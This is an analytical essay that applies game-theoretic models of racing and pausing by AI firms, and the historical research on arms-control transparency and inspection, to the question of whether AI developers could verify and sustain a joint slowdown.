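Florida tried to go further in September, when it asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training its most capable models after this request. OpenAI's own account attributes this pause, its second, to a model's access to the internet, though the reported comment makes it sound as if the lawsuit caused it. The pause lasted less than two weeks, and the judge hadn't ruled by mid-November.

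Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining 12 days after the statement that called it unsafe. A company about to sell shares has good reason to care about a statement like that. But Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, and the staff moves that came with the delay probably took longer than 12 days to plan. The statement may have affected the timing or how he presented the decision.

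Some legal pressure discourages caution. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit, reported by CBS News, that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so companies that agree to slow down in response to public concern may face a legal risk they would avoid by racing.

Local opposition to data centres could slow AI development, even if nobody intends it to, by making computing power scarcer. But four technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg, so opponents would have to block a great many projects to have much effect. AI developers could also build where there is less opposition, or give research priority over customers when computing power ran short.

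If the California lawsuit succeeded, it would directly affect the speed of AI development, since the nonprofits want to block further development of frontier AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge might well hesitate to halt a whole industry under an unfair competition law. Even a narrow order against AI systems directing their own research would be difficult to apply, because the court would need to know how much of each company's research AI was already directing. For Anthropic, the court could start with the published figures, but Google and Meta have published nothing as detailed.

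## When being able to see a rival makes a joint slowdown hold

AI companies could also slow down together without a court order or a new law, if each could see that the others had slowed too. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University published two models of this in 2026. In one, each firm decides when to stop for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a delay. In the other, each firm chooses how fast to go and can hide its progress for a while. In both models, firms slow down only if doing so increases their own profits.

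### How fast news of a stop has to travel

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe two equally advanced firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same fixed speed. A firm that stops can never restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has already built. Five quantities determine what the firms do:

- *α* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows while it keeps developing.
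- *β* is the rate at which its profit shrinks while its rival keeps developing.
- *λ*, the hazard, is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. It applies as long as at least one firm is developing.
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values later profit.
- *ω*, the news rate, is how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The delay is random and averages 1/*ω*.

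Suppose first that news is instant and that the hazard rises as the technology advances. While *λ* is below *α*, a firm gains more from continuing than it loses from the risk of disaster. Once *λ* is above *α*, it would rather stop if its rival stops too. It can count on this because the rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop as well. Both firms therefore stop when *λ* reaches *α*.

Perfect visibility lets the firms end the race, but later than they would like. When both keep developing, each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, so profits grow at only *α* − *β*. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.25, the firms stop at a hazard of 0.5, although both would have earned more by stopping at 0.25.

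To study delayed news, Fudenberg and Koh fix the hazard at a level above *α*, so that both firms already want a joint stop. The question is whether either would stop first. A profit that starts at 1 and loses value at a total rate *k* is worth 1/*k*, which gives the value of each option:

1. If both firms race until disaster, profits grow at *α* − *β* but lose value at *r* + *λ*. Racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*).
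2. If both firms have stopped, only discounting remains. A joint stop is worth 1/*r*.
3. If one firm stops first, its profit shrinks at *β* and the hazard continues until the rival hears the news and stops too. Stopping first is worth (1 + *ω*/*r*)/(*r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*).

Stopping first is exactly as good as racing when

(1 + *ω*/*r*)(*r* + *λ* − *α* + *β*) = *r* + *λ* + *β* + *ω*.

Most of the terms cancel, leaving *ω*(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/*r* = *α*. The minimum news rate is therefore

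*ω* = *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*).

Fudenberg and Koh use *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25. The minimum is then 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 units of time.

That minimum speed is surprisingly low. With a hazard of 1, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, so the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the rival before the disaster. A firm will still take that chance, because a joint stop is worth 10 and racing only about 1.18. A more dangerous technology lowers the minimum further, since it makes racing less attractive.

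When news travels more slowly than the minimum speed, the two firms might still stop together, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Above that speed, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

The firms may not stop promptly, though. Each would rather stop second, because it can gain ground until it learns that the other has stopped. With the numbers above, this advantage is worth about 7.5/*ω* if news travels fast, while each firm loses about 7.5 for every unit of time they put off stopping. A firm that holds out for longer than the average news delay therefore loses more than it could gain. Halving that delay roughly halves how long the firms hold out.

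### When faster news does harm

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop if it heard the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a "crazy" type that never stops. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean about an 8% chance that it is.

Either the firms can now both stop on an agreed date, without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

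On the agreed date, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation, because a firm that waits for proof spends less time exposed to disaster. But it also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm at odds of 0.09, with the other numbers as before.

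| News rate | Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof instead | Stop first | Race until disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

At a news rate of 0.3, stopping on the agreed date is better than waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped, so the agreement can hold. At a rate of 1, waiting is better, so both firms would wait, neither would ever see the other stop, and they would race until disaster. Neither has a reason to stop first at that rate, because stopping first is worth less than racing. At a rate of 2.5, stopping first is worth more than racing, so at least one firm has a reason to stop.

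The turning points follow from the same values. A firm that stops on the agreed date beside a crazy rival gets 0.74 instead of 1.18 from racing, a loss of about 0.44. If the rival is rational, stopping on time instead of waiting for proof gains the firm 5/(*ω* + 0.6). At odds of 0.09, the gain outweighs the loss only if 0.09 × 5/(*ω* + 0.6) is at least 0.44, which requires a news rate *ω* of about 0.43 or less. Stopping first is worthwhile only if 0.09 times its advantage over racing when the rival is rational is also at least 0.44, which requires a news rate of about 1.79 or more. At news rates between about 0.43 and 1.79, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

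With these numbers, the formulas imply that faster news destroys cooperation in this way only when a firm puts the probability that its rival is rational at roughly 7% to 12%. If the firm is more confident than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed date stops working, so there is no gap in which neither works. If it is less confident, an agreed date never works, and below about 5% even instant news can't make stopping first worthwhile. The range depends heavily on the hazard, and at a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 it is about 34% to 42%.

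Fast news doesn't guarantee that firms stop racing either. At odds of 0.09, Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 75% when the news rate is 2.5, and still about 30% when news is instant. The actual chance could be much smaller, but some trust is needed however good the monitoring is.

In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify", concluding that a slowdown would need both regular sharing of information about AI development and tools to check that the information is true. That seems right but incomplete. In the model, verification without trust is risky because firms begin with a fixed level of trust, and better monitoring doesn't raise it until a stop has happened. In practice, companies could build trust beforehand by keeping smaller promises. The pauses of 2026 may have helped a little,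 though safety incidents prompted most of them.

### Keeping pace while internal models stay hidden

Permanent stops are rare in the AI industry, and the pauses of 2026 were all temporary. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety work advances at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1.

There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm's capabilities don't get ahead of safety work. If they do, the firms face a risk that may grow as the gap widens. Pacing means that both firms develop at speed *g* and stay level with safety work, while racing means that both develop at full speed. As before, *α* measures how much a firm's profit rises with its own progress, *β* measures how much it falls with its rival's progress, and *r* is the discount rate.

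Firms can see each other's released models but not their internal ones. Each new model stays hidden for a fixed time, *L*, and earns money or creates risk only after release. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore run at full speed for a time *L* while its rival keeps to speed *g*. The rival then finds out and races too, but the cheater keeps the lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that it has built up.

Whether the firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever capabilities are ahead of safety work, there are three cases:

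1. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing can't last at any lag. The danger is so small that both firms would earn more by racing.
2. If *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) but below (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last only if *L* is short enough.
3. If *λ* is (1 − *g*)*α* or more, pacing can last at any lag. Cheating is so dangerous that a firm wouldn't do it even if its rival never found out.

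For hazards that grow with distance, the paper replaces *λ* with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

Visibility makes the difference only in the middle case, where a firm would cheat if nobody ever found out but not if its rival found out at once. To find the longest lag that works, compare what a firm earns by pacing with what it earns by cheating. Pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). Cheating is worth *B*(*L*), which is the sum of two parts, one for the time when the rival still paces and one for the race that follows. With a constant hazard, the paper's formula reduces to

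*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−*kL*))/*k* + e^(−*kL*)/(*k* + *β*(1 − *g*)), where *k* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*.

One of the paper's examples uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2 with a rising hazard. With the same values but a constant hazard, the middle case covers hazards from 0.5 up to 1, and pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4.

At a hazard of 0.7, *k* is 2.2 and cheating is worth about 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2*L*). This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.2*L*) is 0.648, so the lag *L* is about 0.20 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, *k* is 2.4 and cheating is worth about 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*). This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4*L*) is 0.232, so the lag is about 0.61.

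| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

Raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore triples the tolerable lag. A cheater builds a lead that raises its profit above what it would earn if the firms were level, by about 10% at a lag of 0.20 and about 36% at a lag of 0.61. At the higher hazard, the firms keep to the slowdown despite the larger gain from cheating because a race would probably end much sooner.

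Translating these lags into months would be a mistake. If one unit of time were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean firms valued a dollar of next year's profit at about five cents today. The example doesn't show whether a lag of three to nine months, Kokotajlo's guess for real companies, is short enough.

In the middle case, the threat of retaliation that sustains pacing is credible, because a firm that discovers cheating does best by racing, whatever it believes about the rival's remaining hidden models. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even in the high-danger case. Shorter lags can make a joint slowdown possible, but the firms still have to expect each other to take part.

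These expectations matter because whether slowing down benefits a leader depends on what its rival does after catching up. The paper shows this in a version where firms see each other's progress immediately. A leader on the safety line slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, neither faces any further risk. If the rival instead keeps racing, and the leader races again once they are level, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, less than the 0.3448 it would get by never slowing down.

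Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead, which real companies may resist. It may fail if the firms start too far ahead of safety work. They may prefer to keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take a long time, and they would lose growth while remaining exposed to disaster. Visibility alone doesn't fix this, but faster safety progress or more patient firms would help.

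The assumption that hidden models are harmless fits AI poorly, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A hidden lead could also grow faster than the mathematical model allows, because developers use unreleased AI models in their research. For both reasons, these numbers understate the danger of long lags.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. In their model, faster information always makes pacing easier to sustain. Faster news can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms doubt that their rival will ever stop, but Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include that doubt. Monitoring could therefore help less when companies have little trust in each other.

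### More rivals and less agreement about the danger

Both papers study two firms, but several companies train frontier models. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a joint stop works for any number of firms if news is instant and there is no doubt about rationality. The last remaining firm would stop, the one before it would stop because it knows this, and so on back to the first.

When companies doubt each other, a joint slowdown is much harder to hold in a larger group. Suppose a company thinks that each rival has a 90% chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are willing is 90% with one rival, but only 59% with five. Everyone still faces the risk of disaster if even one company at the frontier keeps going, so a level of trust that is more than enough for two companies may be too low for six.

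Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find another way in which the number of firms matters. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Publicity about research speedups could therefore undermine a slowdown if it brings in serious newcomers, even if it also gives the existing companies a clearer view of each other.

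The companies would also have to agree about the danger. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the two firms face the same hazard and know what it is. Real developers disagree about it. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and one company believes the hazard is 1 while the other believes it is 0.4. The second company will keep developing even after it sees the first one stop, because it thinks the profit is worth the risk. It behaves exactly like the "crazy" rival, although it is acting rationally given its beliefs. Evidence about the danger might persuade it to stop.

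Roussel and colleagues call one version of this problem "Subversion". The leader fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, so it pauses. The laggard is less afraid and sees a chance to overtake, so it races. Making the leader's pause more visible would only make that chance to overtake easier to spot.

When firms stop also depends on whether the danger persists afterward. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that it disappears. If the models already built instead pose a permanent risk, stopping only prevents that risk from growing. Firms then stop when *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*) reaches *α*, where *λ*′ is how fast the hazard rises as the technology advances. A severe but constant hazard would never stop the race, because another advance would add profit without adding risk.

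The results also change if companies can restart after stopping. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting could support an earlier stop than their main model allows, but could also prolong a race. They are still working on this case, which is the closest to the temporary pauses of 2026.

### Copying, sabotage and the cost of watching

A laggard can also catch up by copying. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the United States had accused Chinese AI firms of copying models on an industrial scale. Fudenberg and Koh leave copying out of both of their models and treat information about rivals as free.

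*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) accounts for both copying and the cost of monitoring. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower soon has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader whose rival depends on copying can therefore pause for longer than its lead before the rival catches up.

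Better security would give the leader even more time. If the leader halved the rate at which its discoveries leaked, a rival would need about 15 months to catch up. Publishing methods would shorten that time, so a country that wanted to be able to pause safely would have reason to keep its methods secret while being open about whether it had paused.

A joint pause also becomes more fragile as it goes on. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months even while both countries hold their models where they are. A follower that started cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The gap between the countries' models would stay the same during the pause, but each country would have less time to notice cheating and respond, so a detection lag that was safe at first could later be too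 long.

Imperfect monitoring can be enough to make a slowdown hold. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of catching the follower within the first 12 months makes cheating unprofitable. But monitoring has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so the agreement can last only until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all. It also can't start at the original cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

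These dates depend on invented values for winning, losing and monitoring, as Gan acknowledges. The general pattern seems more reliable, since it requires only that computing power keeps growing during a pause. An agreement that also limited computing power would weaken the pattern.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, disagrees with Gan about whether greater danger helps a joint slowdown last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger sustains the slowdown however long each side takes to see what the other is doing, because a cheater would risk its own profits. In Gan's model, countries value control over the future so highly that one may cheat anyway. In a scenario where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the other country would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating.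 The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Public warnings about the danger could therefore make governments more eager to sign an agreement but less willing to enforce it.

A country also needs time to respond after it catches a cheater. Gan finds that a one-month delay in restarting would shorten the agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such a delay could arise if an agreement relied on restrictions built into AI chips and a cheater secretly found a way round them in advance. Its rival would then have to work out how to remove the restrictions from its own chips before it could respond. The same paper points out that if detection were almost immediate, a cheater would have to do something decisive within hours to benefit.

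Players in these models cannot sabotage a rival's project, whereas states can in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's form of deterrence. The threat of sabotage could discourage cheating, but it also gives a state that wants to keep its agreement a reason to hide where its data centres are.

The leader could also offer the laggard something in return for holding back. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact works because the laggard could resume racing if the leader broke its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. Both sides would therefore need to know roughly how large that gap was.

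### Why a speedup figure is a different kind of evidence

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm learns how capable its rival's models are. Neither firm learns how much AI has sped up its rival's research, so the results don't show that publishing that figure would make a slowdown easier.

A reported speedup doesn't show whether a company is racing or pacing, since a company with a high speedup could be holding its models back until safety work catches up, and one with a low speedup could be racing as fast as it can. Even data about computing power can mislead a rival, as OpenAI's August figures for its Astra models could have done. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, news that a company has stopped never misleads its rivals.

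A rival can learn from a speedup figure how much a company could gain by cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the top speed is 1 and both firms know it. Suppose automated AI research raised it to 2 while safety work continued at 1/2. A cheater would then build three times the lead during the same hidden lag. Redoing the calculation with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 moves the middle case from hazards between 0.5 and 1 to hazards between 1.5 and 3. Firms could pace at hazards of 0.7 and 0.9 before, but they would now race even if they could see each other perfectly.

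Speeding up safety work by the same factor wouldn't restore pacing at those hazards, because the middle case would still start at 1. But faster firms would get further ahead of safety work sooner, which would probably also raise the hazard and push them back towards pacing. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the hazard grows, and nobody has measured that.

The capability data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December is closer to what the models require. In principle, a rival could use it to check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. For that, the data would have to cover internal AI models as well as released ones, and reach rivals before a hidden lead became worth having.

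## What research on military rivalries says about openness

In Fudenberg and Koh's models of a slowdown, firms always interpret news about their rivals correctly, but governments often misread news about theirs. Governments have been counting each other's warships and missiles for more than a century, and political scientists who study those rivalries disagree about whether more openness would have made the rivalries safer.

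The case for openness is that states sometimes arm, or even fight, because they have misjudged each other. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera: "Anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war." It also cites James Fearon's argument that imperfect information can lead two states into a war when both would have preferred a bargain (IGCC, 2011).

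### The missile gap

The best-known example of misjudgment is the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket that October. American intelligence agencies couldn't see how many of these missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they estimated how many its factories could build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged high estimates by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

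| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 forecast for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 forecast for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| September 1961 estimate of the current number | 10–25 |
| Number that historians now give for September 1961 | about 4 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. It still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces.

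McNamara's remark supports the case for openness, but it also shows that openness has to cover future plans as well as existing weapons. The United States installed most of its Minuteman missiles after U.S. officials knew that the missile gap was a myth. Pressure from the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign promises probably contributed. But satellites could count only existing launchers, and McNamara had needed to know what the Soviets intended to build over the next several years.

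The correction also affected the Soviets. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. The Soviets already knew how few missiles they had, but they learned from the speech that Washington knew too, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. A year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians regard as partly an attempt to narrow the gap cheaply. In the models of racing, a laggard relaxes when it learns that it is far behind, but the Cuban crisis suggests that this holds only when the laggard has no quicker way to narrow the gap.

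### What each side already knows

Information can calm a rivalry only if it is new to someone. *Promoting Peace with Information* (Lindley 2006), a book published in 2007, examines how international institutions have tried to keep the peace by supplying information. Its cases are the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage disputes after Napoleon's defeat, and United Nations missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. It draws on historical records, interviews and field research.

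Lindley counts knowledge of intentions, as well as of capabilities, as part of openness. The methods he studied range from inspections and diplomatic meetings to posters, radio broadcasts and plays, according to the Kroc Institute's *Political scientist writes new book on information as a tool for peace*.

He found that monitors in buffer zones, as in Cyprus and the Golan Heights, had surprising difficulty making the two sides better informed. One likely reason is that armies facing each other across a narrow strip of land already watch each other closely. The missions in Namibia and Cambodia, which were helping to rebuild the countries after wars, had more success. They used broadcasts and other publicity to refute dangerous rumours among people who had few reliable sources of news.

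Information can also help a state threaten its rival, because a state that knows exactly how weak its opponent is can demand more. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) cites Lindley's finding that what states learn through official monitoring can assist coercive diplomacy.

### Openness during a crisis

In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Soviet-Chinese border dispute of 1969. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Finel and Lord concluded that openness often made matters worse. They couldn't tell how openness affected the outbreak of the First World War, and in one crisis a lack of openness seems to have helped ease tensions.

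One of their cases is the war between Israel and Egypt in June 1967. Israel was an open society, so Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow its politics in the press. He read belligerent statements by Israeli leaders alongside reports that the public was divided over how to respond. He could find support in this mix for whatever he already believed, and he decided he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain.

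Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, although both had free newspapers and fairly open governments. The press in each country played up the other's threats and played down its conciliatory remarks. Senior officials ignored much of the coverage and kept talking in secret, and France eventually accepted a humiliating defeat. Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have started, or might have ended sooner, with less openness.

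In both crises, the rivals knew plenty about what people on the other side were saying but too little about what the government would do. Lord adds in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* (2001) that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before the Gulf War, when he took weak support for war in Congress as a sign that the United States wouldn't fight. She also points out that some conflicts don't come from misunderstanding. If two governments want incompatible things, learning more about each other may only make that clearer.

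Seven cases are too few to show how often openness does harm. The study also covers only crises, so it leaves out any dispute that openness settled early, which makes openness look worse than it is. Lord thinks openness is good for international politics on balance, but she suspects that peace may produce openness rather than the reverse. If so, governments could become secretive again just when a rivalry turned dangerous.

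### Publicising other countries' violations

Finel and Lord studied what states reveal about themselves, while Carnegie and Carson studied what happens when one state exposes another for breaking an international rule. Carnegie and Carson identify two ways exposure can lead to more violations, although it is usually expected to shame the violator and reassure everyone else that cheats get caught.

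Revealing that some are breaking a rule can lead others to break it in two ways. The first is called the pessimism mechanism. People obey some rules partly because they think most others do, and studies of tax compliance and alcohol laws have found that people may break rules more often once they learn how common violations are. The second is called the threat mechanism. A state that learns its neighbour is building nuclear weapons may want its own for protection, even if it still thinks nearly all other states are obeying the rule against them.

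Their model has three countries. One may break a rule, an enforcer can see whether it has, and a third decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer publicises a violation if exposure would make the violator stop, or if the violation can't be reversed but poses little threat to others. It hides the violation when the violator won't stop and other countries would feel threatened enough to copy it.

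In an early presentation of the research, Carnegie and Carson (2014) used declassified documents to compare this prediction with American decisions about 13 nuclear weapons programmes. They report that the United States hid what it knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan and pre-1990 Iraq, countries it didn't expect to back down. It publicised those of Taiwan, South Korea and North Korea, where it thought pressure could work. It didn't expect Brazil or Argentina to back down either, but it publicised their programmes because other states were less likely to react.

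American intelligence agencies concluded in the late 1960s that Israel could build nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was new, and officials feared that Arab states would respond. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". There was no major leak until the 1980s, and Carnegie and Carson judge that the treaty suffered little damage.

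These documents are good evidence that American officials feared the effects of publicity, but weaker evidence that the officials were right, since nobody knows how many countries would have reacted to an announcement about Israel. Secrecy also has a drawback, because if an enforcer conceals violations often enough, other governments may stop believing that it enforces the rule.

Sharing information privately can avoid some of these problems. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2017) argue that states often want to report violations but hold back to protect their spies and methods. An international institution that can keep secrets makes it safer for them to share what they know. It could help organise pressure on a violator without giving the evidence to the violator's neighbours or the press.

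### The trade-off between monitoring and security

Agreements between rivals to stop arming are rare, even though both sides could save money and inspections could in principle catch any cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is the other information inspectors would gain. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

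In their model, one state might arm in secret. The other can attack it, build up its own forces, or offer concessions in return for restraint. Any deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but reveals so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

The first requirement is

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *τ* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *G* is how much better off the cheater is if it ends up armed than if its rival punishes it. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict, and *δ* is how much a payoff next period is worth now.

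For illustration, let *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 1, *G* = 4 and *k* = 0.1. The inequality becomes 0.18 + 0.72*τ* ≥ 0.62, so monitoring has to detect at least 61% of attempts.

The second requirement limits how much inspections can reveal. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10, and without inspections a war would be worth 6 to the monitoring state and 3 to the other. The paper's formula then implies that a deal is possible only if inspections raise the 6 to no more than about 6.3. Inspections that detect 65% of attempts and raise it to 6.1 would allow a deal, but inspections that raise it to 6.5 would not, even if they detected every attempt.

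In this model, fear of cheating prevents an agreement only when the inspections that would remove the fear are too dangerous to accept. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always be enough to make an agreement possible, however quickly a cheater could arm.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. One set concerned Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already placed spies in inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's secrecy as a sign that it had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

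Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance with the naval treaties. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed because its military stocks were low. The head of its navy worried about showing "the bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, and British officials feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how low those stocks were.

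The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they negotiated over medium-range missiles in the 1980s. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty let inspectors continuously monitor a missile plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

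These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The states also had other reasons to refuse limits, so not all of that spending can be attributed to the trade-off. But the 1987 treaty is good evidence that the trade-off matters, since the inspection terms delayed agreement until the last stage of negotiation.

### Technologies with both military and civilian uses

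Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make this trade-off worst. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons, which made 29 cases because some changed over time. For each case, they judged how easily an observer could tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widespread the technology was in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and doing so exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

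| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for limits | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits possible with spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: limits possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

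How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart may change over time. In 1964, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, the Soviets launched spacecraft and missiles from the same sites on similar rockets. The Americans wanted inspections to tell the two programmes apart, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used separate launch sites. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the change in the rockets.

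Spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and were also unwilling to let Soviet inspectors examine satellites that the American armed forces had come to depend on. Talks on a ban failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

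Only five of the 29 cases are in the group with almost no limits, and many of the ratings depend on judgment. The one agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong there too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one in little besides its code, and a state that let inspectors examine that code might expose many of its other military and commercial systems. They suggest that governments try to limit how states use AI rather than which systems they possess. The drawback is that others can respond only after the harm has happened.

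Their forecast mainly concerns military uses of AI, and frontier training might be easier to monitor in one respect, because a very large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But developers can quickly change what they do inside it. An observer who counted only buildings and chips would not have noticed when OpenAI shifted computing power away from its Astra models in August.

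### Which capabilities states choose to show

States also reveal information about themselves without any agreement, usually to impress someone. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines capabilities that may stop working once a rival knows about them, such as a cyberattack that depends on an unrepaired flaw. Revealing such an attack might deter the rival, but it might also prompt the rival to fix the flaw.

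Green and Long expect a state's choice to reveal or hide a military capability to depend mainly on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond. They expect a state to hide a unique capability that a rival could quickly counter. It can more safely show one of several similar capabilities if the rival would need years to respond. They also expect revealing a capability to be most useful in a long peacetime competition, when it can change what a rival decides to build.

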